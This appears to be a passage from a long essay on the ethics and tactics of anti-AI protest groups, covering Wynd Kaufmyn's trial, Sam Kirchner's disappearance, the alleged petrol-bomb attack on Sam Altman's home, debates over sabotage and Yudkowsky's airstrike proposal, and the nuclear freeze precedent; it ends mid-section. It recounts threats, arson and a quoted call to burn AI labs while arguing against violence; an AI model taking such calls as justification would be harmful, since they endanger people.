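Brownlee's account is the most favorable to Kaufmyn, because it depends mostly on whether she was sincere. But she could have had a right to do what she did and still have been wrong to do it. Delmas's Samaritan duty fits Stop AI's talk of an emergency, but a rescue has to help somebody. Padlocking an empty office rescued nobody directly, so the blockade counts as a rescue only if the publicity made a halt more likely.

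### Is a disputed risk an injustice?

Nobody in Birmingham disputed that the lunch counters were segregated, whereas OpenAI's opponents object to a harm that may never come. At a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger of Evitable said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). On that comparison, exposing people to a grave danger wrongs them even if the harm never comes, but the companies' defenders doubt that the danger exists.

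People impose small risks on each other all the time, for instance by driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this standard, because nearly everyone gains from roads and the law limits how dangerously anyone may drive. Frontier AI meets it less well, because a farmer in a poor country faces the same risk of extinction as an OpenAI shareholder but can expect far less of the profit. The companies can answer that new medicines would benefit the farmer too, which might justify a tiny risk, but hardly the 5% chance of a very bad outcome that the median AI researcher estimated.

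Imposing a risk can be unjust, but Rawls also wanted the injustice to be clear. He advised protesters to concentrate on violations of equal liberty, because disputes about economic policy depend on theories and statistics over which reasonable people differ. Forecasts of extinction are at least as contested. Kaufmyn's best reply was to quote Sam Altman's remark about "lights out for all of us". If the head of OpenAI concedes the danger, the dispute is only about its size. It is also fairly clear that nobody asked the public to accept it. This supports a protest against taking the risk without permission or safeguards, but it is much weaker support for Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban.

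### Lawful means and short deadlines

When Stop AI chained OpenAI's doors in February 2025, lawful campaigning had achieved little in the United States. California's governor had vetoed a safety bill for the largest models five months earlier, and Donald Trump had just revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. But the campaigns were small and new. Rawls required protesters to try lawful means only until further attempts reasonably looked hopeless, and in early 2025 a fair-minded person could have disagreed with another about whether the campaigns had reached that point.

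Stop AI had a weaker case for breaking the law by the time of its sit-in outside Anthropic in November 2026. Bills to ban superintelligence were before Congress and the British parliament, and although neither was likely to pass, lawful campaigns were growing fast and politicians had begun to respond. Kaufmyn herself seems to think lawful routes are still open. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Stop AI was turning from AI executives to the city's supervisors because, in her words, "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She was especially hopeful about the board's president, whom she knew from her years at City College.

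A short deadline might excuse protesters from waiting. Rawls allowed that some injustices, such as a sudden ban on a defenceless minority's religion, are so extreme that nobody has to try lawful opposition first. King had postponed his protests until after a mayoral election, but told the clergymen that "wait" had almost always meant "never". If Kaufmyn is right that extinction could come within one to three years, a campaign that needs ten years could succeed too late.

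But a short deadline is a reason to choose a faster method, and the blockades are not obviously faster. They can't stop a training run, so they have to work by persuading the public to press the government, which is the same slow route the marchers take. The deadline is also Stop AI's own forecast, and any group could exempt itself from Rawls's second condition by predicting disaster sooner. A deadline that outsiders find credible would be a better basis. Jacob Coxon's report that AI developers privately fear the end of the decade comes closer to that than Stop AI's figure does.

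### Who else could chain a door?

Stop AI easily meets Rawls's condition about disorder, since its press conferences draw about twenty people. The harder question the condition raises is who else could make the same claim. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer could think a pause would kill millions, and could chain the doors of a regulator that was delaying a new model. On Brownlee's account, Kaufmyn has to judge that person as she judges herself, so if she would call them sincere but mistaken, she can't object when others describe her that way.

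She met the condition about punishment. Before the trial she said that she was willing to accept the consequences, and she later went to jail. Her plea of not guilty was consistent with this, since King contested his own conviction all the way to the Supreme Court and served his sentence in 1967 after losing. He might have had more trouble with her tone, which didn't always fit what he meant by breaking the law lovingly. Her message to the companies' leaders was "Regain your humanity", but speaking from jail on the news programme Democracy Now!, she said that they "don't care about us" and expect to become immortal by uploading themselves.

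Some people have compared Kaufmyn with Rosa Parks, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity*. Parks broke the segregation rule she was protesting, whereas Kaufmyn does not object to trespass law. Rawls accepted that protesters sometimes have to break a different law from the one they oppose. Stop AI would have to do this in any lawbreaking protest, because it objects to the absence of a law.

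### The democratic objection

Many supporters of democracy would say that a few dozen people have no right to force their forecast on a country that may not share it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this problem in *A Matter of Principle* (1985), when protesters were breaking the law to oppose American nuclear missiles in Europe. He thought their case differed from Martin Luther King Jr.'s because they were resisting a policy they considered dangerous for everyone, rather than unjust to a minority. They could still justifiably break the law to make the majority listen. They had a much weaker case for making the policy so burdensome that the majority gave it up without changing its mind, since elections exist to settle disagreements about what is good for everyone.

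This objection defeats Stop AI's early hope that a few people could end AI development by repeatedly blocking doors, but not the case for a sit-in that tries to get people's attention.

Protesters reply that the companies are the ones forcing a decision on everybody. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody may impose a grave risk on people without their consent, or at least the consent of a government that answers to them.
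2. Companies trying to build superintelligence impose such a risk.
3. No electorate or legislature has agreed to it.
4. So the companies are overriding the public, and the protesters are resisting them.

The third step is true if agreement means a vote. In the 2023 poll that Stop AI cites, most Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. But elected governments know what the companies are doing and have declined to stop them, and voters can replace those governments. Democracies allow most new technologies this way, and few people call that usurpation.

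The argument for breaking the law is stronger for people outside the United States. A Nigerian or a Briton would die in the same catastrophe as a Californian but has no vote on whether the US government lets OpenAI continue developing AI. King's complaint about laws imposed on people without a vote applies to them fairly well.

Even so, if the companies lack the public's consent, so does Stop AI, a handful of people in San Francisco who don't speak for Nigerians either. The most natural conclusion is that somebody should ask the public to decide, through legislation, a treaty or the citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug wants. Protesters could reasonably break the law to demand such a decision, but they would have a harder time defending a blockade meant to impose a permanent ban before that decision.

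### How uncertainty cuts both ways

Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10% and that a blockade has one chance in a million of preventing it. With eight billion people alive, the blockade would save 800 lives on average:

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.000001 = 800$$

That benefit would easily outweigh the harm of locking a door. But the blockade might also discredit a campaign that would otherwise have won a pause. If the chance of that is also one in a million, the net expected benefit is zero, and if it is two in a million, the blockade causes 800 deaths on average. Raising the estimated risk above 10% increases both the benefit and the damage, so people who become more afraid of AI have more reason to care whether blockades work, but their fear isn't evidence that blockades do.

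Uncertainty about AI counts more heavily against the companies than against the protesters who blockade them. If OpenAI is wrong about the danger, nobody may be left to correct the mistake, whereas protesters who are wrong can end the blockade. The permanent ban that Stop AI wants would be a more lasting mistake if AI turned out to be safe, because people would never get its benefits. Someone who is unsure therefore has better reason to support a temporary halt, and to use methods that do little damage if they prove mistaken.

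### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Since its first arrests, Stop AI had wanted a jury to hear about the risk of extinction from AI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were due in court on 6 January 2025 for blocking OpenAI's entrance or the road outside on three days in September and October 2024. Stop AI said the two would plead necessity because OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone", but it expected the case to be delayed. Before any trial, they returned with Kaufmyn and others for the blockade of 22 February 2025.

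OpenAI called 911 that day, and police cited the protesters who would not move to the pavement. According to the San Francisco District Attorney, prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four offences:

- interfering with a business;
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business;
- unlawful assembly;
- refusing to disperse at a riot.

All four were misdemeanours, and she faced up to a year in jail.

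The three defendants were to stand trial in December 2025, but the court moved the date to 29 January. Kaufmyn went on trial alone later in 2026, the first Stop AI member to do so in San Francisco. A judge had already quashed the subpoena that the defence had served on Altman on stage, so he did not have to testify. Stop AI had said that this would be the first time a jury considered the threat of extinction from AI. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend the group's press conference on the opening day. Kaufmyn said this was partly because the court had given her only a few days' notice.

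Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell was the defence's main witness. He argued that companies should have to provide rigorous safety guarantees before developing more capable AI. He later told reporters that Kaufmyn "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished", and that letting private companies create such risks for profit was more unreasonable. As IBTimes UK points out, agreeing with her about the danger does not mean endorsing what she did at OpenAI.

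### What California means by necessity

The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the standard jury instruction on the defence, lists six things a defendant must prove.

| Element | In Kaufmyn's favour | Against her |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency that threatened significant harm | She feared extinction within a few years | Stop AI planned the blockade |
| No adequate legal alternative | Lawful protest had not stopped OpenAI | Police offered her the pavement |
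| No greater danger created | The offices were closed | Chained doors can be a hazard |
| Actual belief that the act was necessary | She was ready to go to jail | Little |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Russell shares her fear | One can share the fear and doubt that a padlock would help |
| No substantial part in causing the emergency | She had nothing to do with OpenAI's work | Nothing |

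Courts have usually rejected protesters' necessity defences on the first two elements. In *People v. Weber* (1984), the defendants argued that the Nuremberg Charter obliged them to act. The court held that the necessity defence was not available, and remarked that people in big cities demonstrate lawfully almost every day. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), the California Court of Appeal refused the defence to people who had committed crimes while demonstrating at an abortion clinic, because abortion was legal and judges will not use necessity to overrule the law's choice of values. Kaufmyn had the same problem, because building AI is also legal.

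A few weeks before the verdict, a ruling in an animal rights case made her position even harder. Wayne Hsiung, a cofounder of the group Direct Action Everywhere, led hundreds of activists onto a Californian egg farm in 2018, where they removed hens they believed were suffering. He had photographs, a vet's view and a law professor's written opinion that he was within his rights. In *People v. Hsiung* (2026), the California Court of Appeal held that this preparation counted against him, because an emergency is something unforeseen. The court also noted that he could have sworn a complaint obliging a magistrate to order a search.

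The ruling on planning would defeat the legal defence of nearly any organised blockade, even though Kaufmyn could fairly argue that no magistrate can stop a training run. The judges quoted an earlier decision about trespassers at a missile plant. The court in that case said that people who defy the law must be "prepared to bear the short-term consequences" and hope that later generations judge them kindly, and King and Rawls would mostly have agreed.

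The same ruling also helped protesters by overturning two of Hsiung's three convictions. Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, one of Kaufmyn's charges, requires a particular state of mind, so the judges decided that Hsiung should have been allowed to tell the jury that he honestly, if wrongly, believed the law of necessity permitted his actions. Roemer (2026), in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*, reports that the attorney general's office objected that "a belief in necessity is now a defense". By July both sides had asked California's Supreme Court to review the case.

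Kaufmyn's jury clearly heard about the danger from AI, but it is less certain that they were allowed to acquit her because of it. IBTimes UK says that she argued necessity and that the jurors rejected it, which implies that Judge Michael Begert let them decide. But he had not yet agreed to the defence when the trial opened, and neither IBTimes UK nor Gazetteer SF mentions the formal jury instruction. After the Hsiung ruling he had good grounds to refuse the defence. If he did, he could still have admitted Russell's evidence to show that Kaufmyn's belief was honest.

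### Verdict, jail and the missing co-defendants

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business, leaving three convictions. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, attributed the dismissal to "first amendment issues", meaning the constitutional protection of free speech.

Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, which credits reduced to seven. She had expected about 30 days. She also had to pay fines and fees, or work them off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the order to stay away. Kaufmyn, by then 69, began her sentence on 14 August 2026.

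Kaufmyn said that the verdict made her "disappointed in humans" and described a wave of grief that her peers had not understood the danger. Rawls described civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice. The twelve jurors may not have rejected that appeal, since they were judging whether she broke the law and could have convicted her even if they shared her fears. She felt more vindicated later that summer, when prominent politicians began to voice similar worries.

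Kaufmyn is apparently the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI. News outlets called her the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had already been held without bond in the same jail after his arrest in December 2025. He was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened, and stood beside her on the steps of City Hall. Reporters covering her trial did not explain why he wasn't tried with her or what became of his charges.

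Kirchner's case stopped when he disappeared. He missed a hearing on 21 November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. When Kaufmyn's trial began, Stop AI's members still had not seen him, and she used the livestream of her press conference to plead with him to get in touch. Whatever his reasons, he did not meet King's condition of accepting the penalty.

### How climate protesters have fared

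Climate protesters have tried the same defence for years, backed by scientists who can measure the harm, but judges have often kept it from the jury. In one British trial that The Canary describes, the judge withdrew the defences of necessity and reasonable excuse, and told one defendant that she could not plead self-defence because there was "no immediate threat". The jury heard no expert evidence about the climate, whereas Kaufmyn was able to have Russell testify.

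A few American courts have been more open to the necessity defense. In 2018 a Boston judge accepted it from 13 people who had obstructed work on a gas pipeline, but only after prosecutors had reduced the charges to civil infractions, so there was no jury. The next year an appeals court in Washington state overturned the conviction of Ken Ward, who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity.

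The closest precedent for what Stop AI wanted is the 2008 trial in Britain of six Greenpeace activists charged with damaging the chimney of the Kingsnorth coal power station. The activists pleaded "lawful excuse", arguing that they had acted to protect property elsewhere from climate change. The climate scientist James Hansen testified for them, and the jury acquitted them.

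## Violence, and who answers for it

Stop AI and PauseAI disagree about whether protesters should block doors, but both forbid harming people. Since late 2025, two men with links to one or both groups have drawn news coverage to that rule. Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's cofounder, disappeared in November 2025 after allegedly threatening OpenAI's staff. In April 2026, prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with trying to kill Sam Altman.

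### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

On 16 November 2025, Stop AI's organisers argued over the wording of their message for a demonstration, and Kirchner walked out of the meeting. Matthew Hall, the group's new leader, says that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kirchner apologised the next morning, but Hall remembers him saying "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members called the police, though nothing came of the call.

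Stop AI expelled Kirchner but stayed in contact with him until the evening of Thursday 20 November. The next day he missed his court hearing, and members found his home unlocked and empty, with his phone and laptop still there. They called the police again and warned the AI companies. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside, and to remove their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

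The accounts of the threat don't quite match. According to Goldman, callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". A police radio recording indicated that he might have bought weapons, and Transformer reported that he had assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy some. Stop AI said in a statement that the colleague had refused him money and feared he might get a weapon, and that the group knew of no specific threat. The public evidence shows that Kirchner had given up on nonviolence and frightened his friends, but not that he had planned an attack.

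The warrant for his arrest is for missing a hearing, not for the alleged threats. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, said in July 2026 that nobody knew where he was.

PauseAI US responded by stressing its distance from Stop AI. It had organised one protest with Kirchner, in February 2024, before he cofounded Stop AI, and said it had never worked with Stop AI itself. It also said its precautions include turning away protest signs that show blood and assigning a volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

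Stop AI's response was warmer towards Kirchner. Its statement disavowed what he had done, but told him that the group cared about him and that he hadn't yet "crossed a line you can't come back from". It ended with the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One critic thought the slogan inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared that he might come to their office with a weapon. The critic also wanted Kirchner never to work on AI again. Seven months later, Gazetteer SF reported that Wynd Kaufmyn still hoped he would rejoin the fight and had told him through a livestream that they could all "go forward in unity". Kindness may be the best way to bring a missing man home safely, but Stop AI could offer him help without offering him a place in the campaign. If it took him back, it would find its commitment to nonviolence hard to defend.

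### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, Moreno-Gama went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was injured. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives, and that he had warned in his writings of "impending extinction".

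| Court | Charge | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| California | Attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, attempted arson, attempted criminal threats | 19 years to life |
| Federal | Possessing an unregistered firearm, which in federal law can mean a petrol bomb | Up to 10 years |
| Federal | Damaging property with explosives | Up to 20 years |

He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, blames a mental health crisis. Courthouse News reported that she told the court he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, and that the prosecution complained she had blacked out most of a doctor's report. By July she was describing his condition at the time as acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov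 cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but that the defence was not yet asking for it. On 8 July a judge set the preliminary hearing, which decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August. The state and federal cases were both still pending.

The police have also considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, though that call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

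Moreno-Gama's links to the campaigns were much weaker than Kirchner's. He had joined PauseAI's public forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) includes PauseAI's statement that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote on the forum, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said he never got any further towards volunteering.

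He also joined Stop AI's open forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it answered with a firm yes, and that he stopped posting several months before the attack. Both groups say he was never a member. That seems fair, since anyone can join an open forum, but each group had some contact with him and a reason to look at him more closely.

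### "If you really believed it"

People who doubt the danger sometimes taunt campaigners by saying that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everybody would be attacking the companies that build it. The argument is roughly:

1. Campaigners say that AI companies are likely to kill everyone.
2. People may use force to stop somebody from killing the innocent.
3. So anyone who believed the first claim would attack the companies.
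4. Campaigners don't, so they must not believe it.

The third step doesn't follow. Law and most moral philosophy permit defensive force only when it is necessary, has a reasonable chance of averting the harm, and does not cause disproportionate harm itself. Someone can be terrified of superintelligence and still see that an attack on an AI company fails these tests.

Campaigners' first objection to violence is that it wrongs the victim. PauseAI called the attack on Altman morally wrong before discussing tactics, and even Elmore, who wants AI developers in prison, wants a court to send them there. An engineer at OpenAI is not directly threatening anyone, whatever her work may contribute to, and many of her colleagues believe they are making the world safer. The forecast of extinction could also be wrong, and a killing based on it could not be undone.

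Violence also wouldn't stop development. A company can replace an executive, and its rivals would carry on in the meantime. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995, and the computer industry grew enormously in those years.

An attack can also bring repression on people who had nothing to do with it. After an opponent of abortion murdered a doctor in Florida in 1993, Congress made it a federal crime to block a clinic's entrance, even peacefully. Stop AI's sit-ins would be an obvious target of a similar law. The US attorney in San Francisco has already promised to treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism. One campaigner, who had phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner, fears that terrorism would lead governments to treat AI as a matter for the security services, out of public view, and make international cooperation harder.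 The campaigns could also lose their most useful allies, since employees who are afraid of campaigners are less likely to speak out as Jacob Coxon did.

The April attack did no visible lasting damage to the movement. PauseAI's sign-ups and marches grew later that year. The quick condemnations may have helped, but nobody knows how fast the group would have grown otherwise. The attack also injured nobody, and a death could have had a very different effect.

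Finally, private certainty is a poor justification for harming anyone. Kirchner's friends said he was suffering under the belief that smarter-than-human AI was imminent and would almost certainly end human life, and that he often talked about AI killing his sister. A person in that state is badly placed to judge whether violence is necessary, and nobody else can check his reasoning before he acts. Others could use the same justification, including people who think a pause would cause millions of deaths.

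The taunt is worse than a bad argument, because it makes violence a test of sincerity. According to prosecutors, Moreno-Gama wrote that he must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". Guido Reichstadter also wanted to show that he meant his warning, but he did it by going hungry and going to jail himself, which shows that people can prove their sincerity without harming anyone else.

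### Airstrikes and treaties

Critics also see violence in what campaigners ask governments to do. Transformer quotes the Stop AI supporter Émile Torres warning in 2025 that people in the AI safety community might start talking about military strikes or targeted killings. Torres mostly blamed Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* in March 2023, a week after the date on the Future of Life Institute's letter, arguing that a six-month pause was too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a ceiling on the computing power that anyone could use. Governments would track every advanced chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, the others should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, and should accept some risk of nuclear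 war to prevent extinction.

This is a call for force, but it doesn't permit private attacks. Under a treaty, governments would announce the rule in advance, apply it to everyone and strike only after a violation, so a country could avoid the strike by stopping. The officials who ordered it would answer to voters, courts or other governments. A man with a petrol bomb gives his victim none of these protections. Most people accept this difference, since they want the police to be able to arrest a dangerous driver but don't want their neighbours to shoot him.

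The distinction leaves open whether Yudkowsky's proposal is a good one. A country that never signed the treaty has not agreed to its penalties, and the United Nations Charter generally forbids attacks on other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the council unanimously condemned the attack. An airstrike on a data centre could also kill the people working there and start a war. These are strong objections to the proposal as foreign policy, but someone can think it reckless without believing that it encourages people to attack Altman's house.

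### Is breaking a machine violence?

A rule against hurting people does not settle whether campaigners may damage property. The best-known defence of sabotage comes from the climate movement. Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, argued in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) that decades of marches and petitions had not stopped companies from investing in fossil fuels. He wanted activists to damage new machines that emit carbon dioxide, so that investors would expect losses and governments would come under pressure to ban them. Years earlier he had helped deflate the tyres of large cars in rich parts of Stockholm.

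Malm concedes that destroying property is a kind of violence, but he thinks it differs fundamentally from violence against people because a car cannot suffer. He opposes harming anyone. If a machine contributes to people's deaths and the state won't turn it off, he sees little reason why its owner's property rights should protect it.

Stop AI and PauseAI both count property damage as violence. Stop AI takes many of its tactics, such as sit-ins and seeking imprisonment, from the political scientist Gene Sharp, who argued in 1973 that sabotage does not belong in a nonviolent campaign. He said sabotage can injure people by accident, requires secrecy, and relies on a few saboteurs, while a nonviolent movement gets its strength from many people refusing to cooperate.

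The campaigner who warned the companies about Kirchner also prefers the broad definition, while admitting that it leaves no separate word for hurting people. Many people use "violence" this way, and a movement that looks violent to them can't restore its reputation by arguing about semantics. Attacks on property can also escalate, since the law often lets owners defend it with proportionate force. Some attacks endanger people whatever the attacker intends, as arson by activists linked to the Earth Liberation Front did. The word "ecoterrorist" came into common use after a fairly small number of such acts, and it misrepresents an overwhelmingly peaceful environmental movement. Graffiti would still not count as violence, because this definition requires force.

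The Altman case supports the worry about danger to people. Ward called the attack a "property crime, at best" in the Associated Press's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home says he was in midst of 'mental health crisis'* (2026). The only damage reported at the house was to a gate, but prosecutors say a guard was there, and a fire at someone's home can easily kill. Whoever threw the bomb could not have been sure it would harm only property.

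Malm's reasoning also applies poorly to AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, so shutting down one machine prevents a little harm even if the others keep running. Superintelligence could come from any developer, so damaging one company's equipment may only help a rival overtake it. The campaigns want a treaty with inspections, which requires governments and companies to cooperate, and sabotage would make both more secretive.

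Under the broad definition of violence, Stop AI's chaining of OpenAI's doors probably doesn't count, because it damaged nothing and the police removed the chain by cutting it. It still put people at some risk because, as PauseAI US objected, chaining doors obstructs the way out of a building. A group that rejects sabotage partly because it can cause accidents ought to worry about blocked exits too.

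### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, holds campaigners partly responsible for what happened. She told Goldman that when prominent people repeatedly insist that extinction is imminent, young and anxious followers looking for a purpose can become radicalised, even if nobody tells them to be violent. She cited *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but said that she was "raising the stakes about doom". She regarded OpenAI's lockdown in November 2025 as a warning that nobody could deny.

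Others had made a similar case before the attack on Altman. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* called for scrutiny of the social dynamics that turn abstract fears into threats against real people. City Journal argued that Stop AI's ideas had given a "moral rationale" to a disaffected young man's fixation on violence. It also credited the group with alerting the police, and suggested that the only thing missing for an assassination was a circle of friends willing to look away.

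Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warns against lumping people who want to regulate AI together with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He says the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned violent after nobody listened to their complaints. Ignoring or mocking people who fear AI could therefore produce the extremism that Weiss-Blatt wants to prevent.

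Campaigners say their groups offer people an alternative to violence. PauseAI attributes the worst acts to people who feel powerless and have lost faith in democracy, and says it offers them hope and a lawful way to act. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks the attack made the group's work more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

Kirchner's case doesn't fit this reply well, because he had an alternative to violence and had helped found the group that offered it. According to Hall, he gave up on nonviolence because the movement was going too slowly, and he preferred gloomier messages than his colleagues did. Weiss-Blatt's theory fits him fairly well, but it fits Moreno-Gama less clearly. Moreno-Gama's alleged writings are about extinction, but if his lawyer is right about the psychosis, he might have found another obsession without AI. Both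 causes can also contribute, with illness making someone violent and ideology influencing whom they attack.

Two cases can't show how often frightening ideas lead to violence. More than 100,000 people signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so violence must be very rare among people who take the danger seriously. Anger about AI can also turn violent without any fear of extinction. In the same month as the attack on Altman, someone fired 13 shots at a politician's house in Indianapolis and left a note that read "no data centers", according to Omni.

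Weiss-Blatt's charge is a moral one, since American law punishes people for advocating violence only when they mean to cause imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. The charge depends heavily on whether the warnings are reasonable. If a frightened patient attacks a laboratory, a doctor who warned of an epidemic shares the blame only if he invented it. Altman and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger have also publicly warned of extinction, so if such warnings make a speaker answerable for violence, people at the AI companies are answerable too.

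Campaigners' choice of words can add to the danger of violence even if they sincerely reject it. Stop AI's early claim that extinction was more than 99% likely leaves a frightened reader little reason for patience. Calling a particular person a murderer, as a Stop AI protester did at a conference, is riskier than warning about a technology because it suggests whom to blame.

John Sherman went further than either, once saying that the "proper reaction" to the risks of AI was to burn down AI labs. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement on extinction risk that Altman signed, hired him in 2025 as its director of public engagement but soon parted ways with him after the remark emerged. Sherman hosts the podcast *For Humanity*, and had interviewed Elmore for the documentary that Weiss-Blatt criticises. In November 2025, the week after OpenAI's lockdown, he launched his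 own organisation to tell the public about extinction risk.

The center was right to let Sherman go, because he had explicitly called a specific violent act proper. But he was soon addressing the same public under another name, which shows how little one organisation's discipline can achieve. That is a reason for other groups to be careful about whom they appear with, but not a reason to treat every warning about extinction like Sherman's remark.

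Groups also have to decide what to do when somebody worries them. Stop AI's members knew Kirchner well enough to recognise the danger, and called the police and the companies even though he was a friend and a cofounder. With Moreno-Gama, the forum's rule worked as intended and he stopped talking about violence there, so nobody in the group heard what he was thinking afterwards. His question about whether violence was a banned subject was hardly grounds for calling the police, but a moderator might have written to him privately to ask why he wanted to know.

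## Earlier movements the campaigns learn from

Campaigners who rule out violence still disagree about marches, blockades and lobbying, and all of them appeal to history. Critics who think a pause is hopeless also appeal to it, usually pointing out that nobody held back electricity or the printing press for long. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) thinks those are the wrong comparisons, because lone tinkerers developed such inventions, while a handful of rich companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between states. Harrison instead studied protests against technologies with powerful backers and estimated how much the protests changed the outcome. Harrison, who had joined AI protests, spent only a few hours on each case, so the estimates are rough guesses.

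None of the usual precedents matches AI closely.

| Case | Visible harm | Expert agreement | Developers | Commercial stakes | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | On the effects of war, not on a freeze | Mainly two governments | Weapons contracts | Unknown |
| Nuclear power | Reactor accidents | Divided over safety | Many utilities | Large | Years, since reactors are slow to build |
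| Climate protest | Heatwaves and floods | Very strong | Much of the economy | Enormous | Decades, though protesters said less |
| Luddites | Lost work and wages | Not needed | Many workshops and mills | Large for the owners | A few years |
| Asilomar, 1975 | None | Broad support for caution | A few university laboratories | Small | Ample, since the work had barely begun |
| Frontier AI | A break-in and lost jobs, but no catastrophe | Divided over extinction | A handful of companies | Enormous | A few years, by campaigners' forecasts |

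### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop building nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. She proposed that both countries halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Under her plan, described in Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the campaign would first persuade peace groups, then churches, unions and professional bodies, then "Middle America", and only after that enter electoral politics. The campaign put its headquarters in St. Louis, far from the East Coast peace groups, to look mainstream.

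On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people rallied in New York, according to the International Disarmament Institute. It was the largest political rally the country had seen. That autumn, the nuclear freeze won referendums in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and about 72% of Americans supported it in polls.

Congress was less supportive of a nuclear freeze. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a call for an immediate freeze. Under the new text, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), a freeze would begin only after both countries had cut their forces sharply to equal levels. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, after 42 hours of debate by Mackay's count in *The nuclear freeze resolution*. The resolution was not binding, and NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported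 a late amendment that would end any freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. The Senate shelved a similar proposal that October by 58 votes to 40.

Ronald Reagan's White House meanwhile adopted the freeze movement's language. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* describes a memo from the Reagan archives in which an aide argued that the administration could not co-opt the movement without using the word "freeze". The White House helped draft a rival Senate resolution that used the word. According to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, 61 senators sponsored the resolution, which would not have restrained new weapons until the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their arsenals to equal levels.

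PauseAI believes a precise demand is hard to replace with a different one. The nuclear freeze was a precise demand, but its opponents kept the word "freeze" and dropped the content. AI executives who now talk of "pacing" could do the same to the demand for a pause. Maar also thinks Reagan took away the movement's momentum in 1983 by announcing a missile shield, which seemed to offer safety without a freeze. AI companies make a similar offer when they say AI systems will do the research needed to make AI safe.

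### Did the freeze campaign bring about arms control?

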